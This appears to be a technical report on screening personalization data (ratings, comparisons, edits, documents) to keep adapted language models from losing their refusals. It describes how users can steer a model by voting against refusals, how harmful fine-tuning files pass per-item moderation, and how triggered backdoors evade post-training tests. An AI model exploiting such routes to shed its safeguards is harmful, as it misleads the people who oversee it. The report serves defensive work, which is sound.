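# Screening personalization data: checks on single items, on whole datasets and on the updated model

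## How personalization data changes a model, and where it can be checked

Personalizing a language model means adapting a general model so that its answers fit one person's tastes and work. This is done with personalization data, which consists of that person's ratings of answers, choices between two answers, edits to drafts, and documents. An item is a single piece of this data, such as one rated answer or one document.

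The practice closely resembles fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads a file of examples and a provider trains a copy of its model further on them. Providers have already trained these models to refuse certain requests, and further training can undo some of that. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence warned in a January 2024 policy brief that customization by fine-tuning is at odds with the guardrails in the base model. A model can stop refusing harmful requests even when the training data looks harmless and every item passed a content filter.

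A service can look for the problem in each item alone (item-level screening), in all of one user's items together (a dataset-level check), or in how the model's behavior changes after the update (a post-update test). Most of the evidence on these checks comes from fine-tuning services and from preference data pooled over many people. One user's history is smaller, arrives a little at a time and reflects one person's habits, so those results may not apply to it.

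### Three routes from feedback to behavior

Suppose a crime novelist uses a writing assistant for a few months, during which she chooses between two answers 200 times, corrects 40 drafts and uploads 12 chapters. These 252 items can change the answers she gets by at least three routes.

One is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the service trains for her and adds to the shared model. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft uses for its fine-tuning customers. A model's weights are stored in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many, which is few enough for a service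 to store an adapter for each user. Training adjusts B and A to make the answers she wrote or preferred more probable. The correction is small, but it applies to every request she makes, including those unrelated to novels.

A few months of feedback is probably enough data for this. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft sets the same minimum but considers 10 examples too few to influence responses noticeably, and recommends hundreds.

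Her choices can also go into a personal reward model, which predicts which answers one user prefers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods of learning personal preferences. In the plainest of them, each user gets a separate reward model, trained on that user's comparisons alone. It assigns a number, the reward r(x, A), to an answer A to a prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two rewards into a probability:

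$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that the user prefers answer A over answer B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 for A gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the difference stays the same.

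Training raises the probability that the formula gives to the user's actual choices by minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability. Each comparison pushes on the reward difference with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the user's choice, so votes that the model rated unlikely change it more than votes it rated likely. If a safety-trained model starts training with a reward for a refusal that is 2 higher than its reward for a compliant answer, a vote for the refusal has a strength of 0.12 and a vote for the compliant answer has a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much.

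A reward model affects answers only when the service uses it. The service can train the language model toward answers with high rewards, or it can have the language model write several drafts and show the user the one with the highest reward. Selecting among drafts can change behavior substantially, even though it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. If the shared model complies with a doubtful request in one draft out of 20, a user who gets a single draft will see a refusal 95 percent of the time. With 16 independent drafts, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one complies, and a reward model that gives refusals low rewards will rank a compliant draft first.

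The remaining route, stored memory, involves no training. The service keeps notes on the user or examples of past choices and places the relevant ones in the prompt. Dong and colleagues tried a version of this by retrieving the three past comparisons whose prompts most resembled the new one, adding them to the question, and asking a language model which answer the user would prefer. The predictions were close to guesswork. The researchers suspect their 7-billion-parameter model was too small to pick up nuanced preferences from examples. The study tested prediction, not the writing of answers, so it is weak evidence about how far memory can sway a current assistant. Memory is easier to reverse than training, because deleting a note removes it from the next prompt, while removing one item's influence from an adapter generally means training the adapter again.

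### Refusals, and why feedback weakens them

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines the user's request, or the part of it that would cause harm, with or without an explanation or a safer alternative. An answer that tries to help but gets the facts wrong is not a refusal. Some answers are harder to classify, such as those that open with a warning and then comply, or that comply too vaguely to be useful. The designer of a check has to decide how to count these, because the rates it produces depend on that decision.

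A model has no separate, locked component for refusing. It refuses certain requests because training has made the words of a refusal more probable than the words of a compliant answer. An adapter changes those probabilities through the weights, and memory changes them through the prompt. Selection with a reward model instead changes which of the model's drafts the user receives.

Some users will practice steering, which means deliberately choosing feedback so that the adapted model stops refusing. In a post about fine-tuning GPT-4, Microsoft gave "bad actors" who adapt powerful models for malicious ends as one reason for its own checks. A user of the writing assistant could vote against every refusal of a mild request for months, then ask for what they had wanted from the start.

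The novelist might cast the same votes. She asks how her burglar would get past a window lock, and the assistant offers a refusal pair, which is two answers where one declines the request and the other complies, in this case by describing the scene. She picks the scene because she has a chapter to finish, but the reward model is trained only on her vote, not her reason. "She dislikes refusals about burglary in fiction" and "she dislikes refusals" fit the vote equally well, and nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula favors the narrower reading. The model may learn to penalize refusals even if her data contains no refusal pairs. If she always prefers the more direct answer, the reward for directness can count against refusals too, since refusals tend to be full of caveats. Dong and colleagues did measure a loss of safety in personal reward models after training on preferences about expertise,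 informativeness and style.

A check on the data often can't tell a user who is deliberately steering the model from an innocent one. It doesn't need to do so to protect refusals, because the effect on the model is the same. Intent matters later, when the service decides what to do about the account.

### Three points of control

The service can stop the novelist's data at three points: before admitting an item, before starting training, and before serving the adapted model.

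At admission the service has one item, and a content classifier can score its prompt, answers and vote. A murder scene from one of her chapters may well score high for violence though it is harmless. The vote about the window lock will probably score low, because on its own it is a mild preference about a mild request. The classifier does not take the other 251 items into account.

Before training starts, the service has the whole file and can check it for patterns that no single item shows. Suppose 25 of her 200 comparisons are refusal pairs and she voted against the refusal in 22 of them. The service can compare that count with other users' counts, and it can also check for repetition and timing, such as 20 of these votes in one evening. It still does not know how training on the file will change the model. That also depends on the starting model, the learning rate and the number of passes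 over the data, so the same file could be harmless in one training run and damaging in another.

Once training has finished, the service can send the updated model a fixed set of harmful requests and compute the harmful-compliance rate, the share of those requests that the model answers. If the model answered 2 of 100 before the update and answers 9 of 100 after it, the update has very likely weakened refusals, whatever the training items looked like. The test does not identify the items responsible, and it covers only the requests that somebody thought to include. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an attacker whose dataset looks completely innocuous and whose tuned model behaves well under evaluation but dangerously when given a trigger that only the attacker knows.

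This is one reason providers also moderate at the time of use. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, warns organizations whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, and cuts off their access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI can also block individual end users if the developer passes an identifier for each one. Such monitoring can catch what earlier checks missed, but only after the adapted model is in use.

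The three points for checking fit an adapter best. Where a personal reward model selects among drafts, the final test has to run on the language model and the reward model together, because neither alone produces what the user receives. Memory involves no training run, so the service must choose when to review the memory file, perhaps each time it has grown by a set amount. The service must also include the user's real memory in the prompt during the test, because otherwise it would only be testing the shared model again.

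### What Azure OpenAI and OpenAI check

Microsoft and OpenAI have published what their fine-tuning services check at some of these points. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check of the training data and another of the tuned model in Azure OpenAI, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide describes a test of the tuned model in the company's own service.

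| | Microsoft: training data | Microsoft: tuned model | OpenAI: tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | At import, before training | After training, before deployment | After training, before deployment |
| Categories | Violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, self-harm | The same four | Thirteen, among them illicit advice, hate, propaganda, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors |
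| Threshold | A fixed severity level | A fixed acceptable rate of harmful output | A preset pass mark for each category |
| On failure | The training job fails | The customer cannot deploy the model | The customer cannot deploy the model |

After each of the three checks, the customer learns which categories failed. Neither company gives the threshold values in these documents. Microsoft does not charge for a training run that fails either of its checks, and it keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable.

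The Azure data check runs before training and, as far as the documentation shows, screens single items, though the result affects the whole file. One customer, Ayala (2025), reported in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that a job had failed for "violence (70)" (RAI stands for responsible AI). The error message also had a field for the numbers of the offending lines, which, together with the count, suggests that a classifier checks the file line by line. Ayala's organization needed those lines to build its own classifier. It already had permission to modify the content filters on deployed models, but this did not help, which is consistent with Microsoft's statement that the thresholds for fine-tuning are separate from any custom filter settings. Microsoft does not describe any check like counting the novelist's votes against refusals.

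OpenAI blocks some training files too. Its guide describes only the model test, so information about the file check comes from developers' complaints. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer ran each line through the moderation endpoint, OpenAI's public classifier, and found hardly anything flagged. OpenAI's system still rejected the file because it contained "too many examples" that violate usage policies, or because it attempted to produce outputs that do. The developer in *Fine-tuning blocked* got the same message after lowering the flagging threshold to 0.001 and finding no flagged entries. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, described a similar mismatch on Azure, which is less surprising because the check was Microsoft's and the classifier was OpenAI's.

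The phrase "too many examples" suggests a count across the whole file. But a stricter classifier that checks each line separately could produce the same rejections, and so could a policy that covers more than the endpoint's categories. We can't tell from these posts which explanation is right, and no outsider has checked the developers' claims that their data was clean. The posts do illustrate that every line of a file can pass the public endpoint and the file can still fail the provider's own check.

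Microsoft tests the tuned model by simulating conversations with it and measuring how often the output is harmful, as it does for its base models. According to a Microsoft transparency note on safety evaluations in general, one GPT-4o model generates adversarial conversations and another labels the risk in each answer from very low to high. The fine-tuning test probably works in much the same way, since it relies on Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics, but Microsoft does not say so outright.

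Both companies test for harmful content in outputs, which is similar to testing refusals but not quite the same. OpenAI's "illicit" category is the closest, since it covers instructions for committing illicit acts. Both companies also describe a fixed pass mark and don't mention comparing the results with those of the model before training. If the pass mark were 5 percent, a model that went from 1 percent harmful answers to 4 percent would pass, but a service that adapts the same model to the same user every month would want to know about that change. A fixed pass mark also doesn't guarantee consistent results. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer retrained on an old dataset with the same seed and settings, and the new model failed a test that the earlier one had passed. A reply attributed this to something that OpenAI had since fixed with an update. This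 is one anecdote, but a service that compares results over time should record the version of the test along with the score.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its deprecations page as of 18 November 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new organizations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out existing organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned models will run until their base models retire, which is 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

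Azure's service will run longer. Under the June 2026 edition of Microsoft's retirement schedule, existing customers can tune the GPT-4.1 models until at least 14 April 2027 and deploy the results until 14 October 2027. For everyone else, tuning ends when the base model retires, which is listed there as 14 October 2026. These dates may change, as Microsoft has already extended the one for GPT-4o. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February post on a Microsoft blog, gave existing customers until at least the end of September 2026 to train GPT-4o, and by June the schedule gave them until April 2027. The description of Azure's checks is undated and names GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so details may have changed for later models. Azure still had some test before deployment in December 2025, when, according to Microsoft's fine-tuning guide,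 the checkpoint from a paused job could be deployed only after safety evaluations.

### Detection rate and false-positive rate

Neither company publishes how often its checks are right. Measuring this requires both the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases that a check flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Suppose a service checks the files of 1,000 users, and 50 of those files are harmful, meaning that training on them would weaken the model's refusals. The check flags 40 of the 50 harmful files, a detection rate of 80 percent, and 19 of the 950 harmless files, a false-positive rate of 2 percent. Of the 59 flagged files, 40 are harmful, so 68 percent of the flags are correct. That share falls as harmful files become rarer, even if the detection and false-positive rates stay the same. At these rates, false alarms outnumber correct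 flags once fewer than about one file in 41 is harmful.

A rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the cases are. In item-level screening, each case is an item, and "truly harmful" usually means that a person or another classifier labeled the text as harmful. In a dataset-level check, each case is a file, and the only direct way to learn whether it was harmful is to train on it and test the result. A filter could therefore detect 99 percent of the items labeled harmful and still flag nothing in the file of a user who spent months voting against mild refusals.

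## Screening each item with a content classifier

A content classifier estimates whether a piece of text contains certain kinds of harmful content. Most current classifiers are language models trained for this one task. For item-level screening, a service runs a classifier on every item before any training.

### From text to decision

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a typical content classifier, gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag in each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. According to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI calibrates the scores to reflect how likely the text is to match each category.

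An item can match a category without being a danger to the model. The violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8. The novelist's murder scene belongs in this category too. A flag on it would be correct by OpenAI's definition, but it would not show whether training on the scene would weaken refusals.

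The service turns scores into decisions with a threshold. *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, describes a rule that rejects text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds 0.5. If the murder scene scores 0.83 for violence and 0.04 for "illicit" (advice on illicit acts), this rule rejects it. A service with separate thresholds, say 0.95 for violence and 0.3 for illicit advice, would admit the scene and be stricter about illicit advice, which matters more for refusals. Microsoft's *Content filter* describes Azure's classifier, which instead assigns one of four severity levels, from safe to high.

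Accuracy also varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision–recall curve for each category. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the detection rate. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the curve plots this trade-off. A perfect classifier would have an area of 1. When OpenAI released the model in September 2024, it measured areas of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that rules based on scores may then need recalibration, so a service should store the model version with each score.

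### Fixed categories and written policies

The endpoint's categories are fixed. So are those of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, which cannot adapt to custom policies, according to *LPG* (2026). Other models take a written policy as part of their input. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge text against rules the user supplies in *DynaGuard*, and OpenAI released two such models under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. A service using one of these models could write a rule that no standard category contains, such as "flag any comparison in which the user chose instructions for a serious crime over a refusal".

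These models often misapply the rules, though. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test with several policies at once and a strict scoring rule, under which an answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label for every policy. The larger model got 46.3 percent of the texts right, and GPT-5 with reasoning got 43.2 percent. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that accuracy at following a changing policy was 65 percent for a general model and 74 percent for a model trained for that task.

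Examples in the policy can make over-flagging worse. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), four general models flagged between 21 and 28 percent of a random set of posts when the instructions included one kind of example, and between 33 and 55 percent with another kind. Human annotators flagged 2.4 percent. A Gemini model stayed below 6 percent throughout, so the method does not always cause over-flagging. Still, a service should test its policy on ordinary user data before relying on it.

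OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still outperform its policy-based models, which are also slow and expensive to run on everything. Internally, it uses smaller classifiers to choose which content a policy-based model examines. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-based approach when the domain is nuanced, labeled examples are scarce and speed matters less. Personalization data fits that description fairly well, because an update can usually wait a few minutes and few services will have thousands of labeled votes about refusals.

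### Error rates of current classifiers

Developers mostly report F1, which combines precision P and detection rate D:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PD}{P+D}$$

A check that detects 80 percent of harmful cases and whose flags are correct 68 percent of the time has an F1 score of 74 percent. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts for its largest model, against 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and counts controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The 90.0 average uses whichever mode did better on each test set, a choice a service can't make in advance. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, loose mode scored 82.8 and strict mode 68.9, while on Aegis, another set, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. Much of the apparent error is disagreement about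 what counts as harmful.

An F1 score alone does not give the false-positive rate. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports results separately for harmful and harmless samples, so readers can calculate both the false-positive and false-negative rates. The samples come from 17 safety benchmarks and were placed in neutral Wikipedia text of various lengths.

| Classifier | Detection rate, 256 words | False-positive rate, 256 words | Detection rate, 32,768 words | False-positive rate, 32,768 words |
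|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9% | 15.3% | 33.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose | 56.5% | 3.6% | 10.3% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 18.9% | 68.9% | 20.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83.0% | 10.6% | 32.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 1.4% |

On short texts, the classifiers with high detection rates also flag many harmless texts. Safety benchmarks tend to include harmless texts that sound dangerous, so false-positive rates on ordinary personalization data are probably lower. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 0.42, 5.88 and 35.71 percent for three systems on the same 238 harmless texts. The lowest rate, from the system the paper proposes, reflects a single false positive, so that system's true rate could easily be 2 percent.

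Specialized classifiers raise fewer false alarms than general models. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), all four specialized classifiers had average false-alarm rates below the general models' mean of 33 percent, though they could miss more harmful text outside the categories they covered.

### What to submit for a rating, an edit or a comparison

For a rated answer, the service can submit the prompt, the answer or both to the classifier. The prompt alone can be misleading because the model may have refused it. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) includes a high-severity hateful prompt whose refusal the filter rated safe. The answer alone can also be misleading, since whether "Yes, but use twice as much" is harmful depends on the question. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

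The best approach is to score the prompt by itself, then score the answer with the prompt as context, and store the two verdicts separately. The verdict on the answer is usually less reliable. In *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed an average of 27 percent of harmful prompts and 43 percent of harmful answers, although the test sets for the two differed. Qwen3Guard is convenient here because it judges an answer in the context of the conversation and labels whether the answer is a refusal.

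When a user edits a draft, the classifier should score the user's final text, since the adapter trains on it. The service should also keep the original draft, because an edit that turns a refusal into compliance resembles a vote against refusing.

Comparisons are harder to screen because the classifier's input normally contains the text but not the user's vote. For example, if a prompt x has a refusal A and a compliant answer B, a classifier that receives only x, A and B gives the item the same score whichever answer the user prefers. No score threshold can therefore separate the two votes, even though they push the reward difference between A and B in opposite directions in a personal reward model.

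| Request | User chose | Likely verdict on the text | Effect of training on the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | Refusal | Flagged | Supports refusing |
| Openly harmful | Compliant answer | Flagged | Weakens refusing |
| Mild or doubtful | Refusal | Not flagged | Supports refusing |
| Mild or doubtful | Compliant answer | Not flagged | May weaken refusing |

Submitting only the prompt and the chosen answer partly solves this problem, because the classifier can then pass a refusal of an openly harmful request and flag a compliant answer. It still cannot distinguish the two answers to a mild request, such as the novelist's about the window lock, because both look harmless.

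A filter that removes every comparison with flagged text can even make the remaining data misleading. Suppose the novelist rejected harmful answers in three comparisons and the filter removed all three because of those answers. Votes against refusals would then make up a larger share of her file than they did before filtering, and the service would have deleted the evidence that she objects to refusals only in fiction.

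### Long documents

Classifiers become much less sensitive as texts get longer. Across the 15 settings that Chen and colleagues tested, the average detection rate fell by about 50 percentage points between 256 and 32,768 words. To find out why, they filled whole texts with copies of the harmful passage, so that the harmful share stayed constant as length grew. Detection then fell only from 85 to 68 percent, compared with 76 to 25 percent when they used neutral filler, so most of the loss comes from diluting the harmful passage.

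*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) found a similar decline in a different kind of classifier, which compares a model's internal activations with those for stored examples. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one, fell from 0.777 on texts of up to 256 tokens to 0.587 on texts of more than 1,000 tokens. Guessing would give 0.5. A chapter of a novel is usually several times longer than 1,000 tokens.

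The obvious remedy is to split the document into chunks, score each one and flag the document if any chunk is flagged. Chen and colleagues tried chunks of 64 to 512 words, choosing the size by text length. The average F1 of six classifiers on their test rose from 65 to 82 percent, but the method required more computation. Chunks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each of the novelist's 12 chapters has 5,000 words, chunks of 256 words turn 12 documents into 240 texts to score. A chunk from the middle of a murder scene may also lack the context that shows it is fiction.

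Some classifiers also produce output in the wrong format when given long texts. At 32,768 words, 40 percent of the outputs from a classifier called WildGuard had this problem. A service should treat such an output as "no verdict", not as a pass or a flag, and retry with shorter chunks.

### What item-level screening does well

Openly harmful requests are easy for a classifier to detect. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores of 97 percent for Llama Guard 4 and 100 percent for the largest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode. A classifier will probably flag instructions for a violent crime, whether a user uploads them or repeatedly approves answers that contain them.

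Single items also need checking for illegal material, because one item can create a legal duty regardless of its effect on the model. The general classifier is the wrong tool for the gravest kind, child sexual abuse material. OpenAI tells developers not to send known or suspected examples to that classifier, and offers approved organizations a separate image classifier.

The check costs little and can run immediately. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, and its text-generation service can return moderation scores for the prompt and the answer along with the answer itself. An application can save those scores and have them ready when the user votes. The decision is also easy to explain, because the application can show the user the flagged item and its category. Policy-based models can add written reasoning, but OpenAI cautions that this may contain invented content, including rules not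 in the policy.

### One flag among 200 items

The service also has to decide whether a flag removes one item or stops the whole update. Microsoft fails the entire job, so Ayala's organization lost a run over 70 flagged lines. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company excludes images with certain content and trains on the rest. A reply in the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, apparently from OpenAI staff, says the system skips some examples but blocks the file for outright violations.

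Stopping the update is a poor response to an ordinary flag because small error rates accumulate. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless items, and a user has 200 items, all harmless. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one flag is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{200} \approx 0.63$$

If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless items, a rule that stops the update at the first flag would block 63 percent of users with 200 harmless items. For the novelist, with 200 comparisons, 40 edits and 240 chunks of chapters, the chance of being blocked is 91 percent. To block only 5 percent of users with 200 items, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless item in 3,900. Most of the measured rates are higher than 0.5 percent.

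In practice the errors are not independent, because one person's items resemble each other. Users would still average one false flag each, but many would have none and a few would have dozens. Those few are partly predictable. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that word blocklists suppress harmless writing by queer people and sex educators, and a violence filter can do the same to a crime novelist's work. Removing only the flagged items lets these users' updates go ahead, but it can still remove much of what makes their data personal.

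### Harmful files without a flagged item

The same classifiers that flag so much harmless text can miss every item in a harmful dataset. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, a study mainly about AI agents that review fine-tuning jobs, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran their eight harmful datasets through OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Training on each dataset had produced a model that gave harmful answers under certain conditions, yet the endpoint flagged no items in most of them.

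The two with the most flags both drew on HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset from Nvidia about the helpfulness of answers. The endpoint flagged 10.75 percent of HelpSteer's items, including a reflection on death and why people fear it. At that rate, a user with 200 similar items would have about 21 flags.

One of these two datasets combined 990 HelpSteer items with 10 harmful ones, and the classifier flagged none of the harmful items. If it flagged those 990 items at the same rate as HelpSteer as a whole, a service that removed every flagged item would have discarded about 106 harmless items and kept all 10 harmful ones. The harmful share would have risen from 1.0 to 1.1 percent.

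Egler and colleagues chose attacks whose items look harmless one by one, so their result does not estimate how often a filter misses harmful files in general. Their datasets also contained example answers for fine-tuning, not one user's votes. But a user steering a model can also choose items that each look harmless. *DataShield* (2026) notes that ordinary content filters also miss data that has no harmful content but weakens refusals, and scores items by the model's internal state instead.

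## Why a set of harmless items can weaken refusals

Training on a file with no harmful items can weaken a model's refusals in at least two ways. The items may all push the model in the same direction, or training on ordinary text may weaken refusals as a side effect.

### What a filter on single items cannot distinguish

Item-level screening gives an item the same result in every user's file. A file therefore passes if each of its items passes, whatever the mix.

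Suppose two users each have 40 refusal pairs about mild requests like the novelist's window lock. One voted for the refusal in 35 pairs and against it in 5, while the other voted against it in all 40. Either vote is a reasonable opinion about a mild request, so the filter admits all 80 items and does not distinguish between the users. A more accurate classifier would not distinguish between them either, because the filter's decision on each item is correct.

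The argument holds only if the filter judges each item on its own and accepts votes both for and against refusals, and if the harm comes from many items together. It fails if one or two items cause most of the harm, since a better filter could reject those. It also fails if the service rejects every vote against a refusal, since that would remove everything from a file containing only such votes. But that rule would also discard every fair complaint about an overcautious assistant, and it would miss a user whose preference for direct answers indirectly counts against refusals.

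A service could instead have the filter count votes against refusals and reject any after the tenth. This is a dataset-level check, because the decision on each vote depends on the rest of the file. Some newer methods score an item by its likely effect on the model's refusals instead of by its content. Adding up those scores could separate the two users, but comparing each score with a cut-off could not if all 40 votes scored just below it.

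### Forty votes against refusing

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how small each vote's effect can be. Let d be the reward for refusing a mild request minus the reward for complying. Suppose d starts at 2, so the personal reward model expects the user to prefer the refusal with probability 0.88. A Gaussian prior with mean 2 and variance 0.1 holds d near that value by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from 2. After n votes against refusing and none for it, training picks the d that minimizes

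$$n\log(1+e^{d}) + \frac{(d-2)^2}{2\times 0.1}$$

The first term measures how badly d fits the votes, and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d = 2 - 0.1\,n\,\sigma(d)$$

For n = 40 the solution is d = 0, because σ(0) = ½ and 2 − 4 × ½ = 0. The reward model's strong preference for refusing has disappeared. The same method gives the other rows below, where there are votes on both sides.

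| Votes against refusing | Votes for refusing | d after training | Probability of preferring the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.91 | 0.87 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.90 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 35 | 1.98 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| 22 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The first vote lowers the probability by about one percentage point. A rule that rejected items for so small a change would reject most feedback. The last row is the novelist's file. An even split also makes the model less likely to refuse, because 20 votes out of 40 is 50 percent support for refusing, down from the 88 percent the model started with.

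The variance of 0.1 is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. With a variance of 0.01, forty votes would leave the probability at 0.84, and with a variance of 1 they would lower it to 0.10. In a real training run, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and any penalty on changing the weights together limit how far the data move the model, as the prior does here.

Votes can also lower the probability further when they are spread over several updates. Suppose the service updates the reward model every month, each time using a new prior with the same variance, centered on the previous month's result. Ten votes a month then lower the probability to 0.41 after four months, compared with 0.50 when the same forty votes arrive together. This is because each new prior pulls d toward its value from the previous month, rather than back toward 2 as the original prior did.

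### Do votes on mild requests affect harmful ones?

The example uses one number for every refusal. If the novelist's votes about fictional burglary change only how the model treats fictional burglary, she gets a better writing assistant without making anyone less safe. The danger depends on whether votes on harmless questions change a learned tendency that also affects how the model responds to harmful ones.

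Suppose the reward advantage of refusing an openly harmful request starts at 5. The reward model then assigns a 0.7 percent probability to the compliant answer being preferred. If forty votes lower the advantage by 2 for all requests, that probability rises to 4.7 percent. If half of the drop applies only to burglary in fiction, the probability rises to 1.8 percent, and if the whole drop does, the probability stays at 0.7 percent.

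Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *Safety Offset Learning*, using example answers instead of votes. They trained models to answer harmless questions that the models initially tended to refuse, then measured refusals of harmful requests. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 91 percent of the questions in one training set and 94 percent in another. After training on the first set, it answered 69 percent of 520 harmful requests, compared with 5 percent after training on the second. A surface cue marked the questions in the second set, so the model could learn to answer questions with that cue without changing its other refusals.

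Removing the cue was not enough by itself. When the model had initially refused only 33 percent of the training questions, it answered 11 percent of the harmful requests after training. So compliance spread to harmful requests only when training had to overturn many refusals and no simple cue could limit it to questions like those in training. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The test also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, so some of those answers may have been useless.

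If this carries over to votes, the novelist is a milder case than you'd expect from her numbers, because "burglary in fiction" is a cue the model could use. A user who votes against refusals in medicine, law and chemistry homework gives it no such cue. Wang and colleagues didn't test votes or a single user's history, so this is only a guess.

Refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones appear linked, but the two behaviors are at least partly separable. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that pushing the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B in a direction associated with refusing reduced harmful compliance from 32.5 to 14.1 percent, but also reduced full answers to harmless prompts from 56 to 38 percent. This fits the observation in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) that stronger safety training can make models refuse more harmless prompts. However, a modified version of the intervention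 raised full answers to harmless prompts to 61 percent while keeping harmful compliance at 27.5 percent.

Other work suggests more separation. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation) between Llama 2's direction for "this request is harmful" and its direction for refusing. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the representations of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused lay among those of requests it answered, away from those of harmful requests it refused. If training on the novelist's votes mostly changed how the model treats wrongly refused requests, it might hardly affect how the model treats harmful ones.

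A tendency to please the user does not always carry over to refusals either. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes training that made a model more or less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree), but its refusals of 296 harmful requests did not consistently change to match. I would not assume that the effect of the novelist's votes carries over to refusals fully, or that it doesn't carry over at all. Its size has to be measured by testing the actual model.

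### Ordinary data with no refusals in it

Refusals can also weaken when the data contains no refusal pairs. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, after tuning two models on public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. One pass over the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-compliance rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent and Llama 2's from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. The Dolly dataset had a similar but smaller effect. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. This is a concern for personal adapters, because a file of 252 items is likely to be trained in small batches.

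Much smaller samples can be enough. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) trained Llama 2 on 100 random Alpaca items for five passes, and the rate rose from 0 to 13 percent on average. It reached 39 percent with 100 random items that asked for lists, and 56 percent with 100 math items. Rewriting the answers to random items as lists raised the rate from 13 to 55.5 percent. A content filter is unlikely to flag the rewritten answers, because only their format changed.

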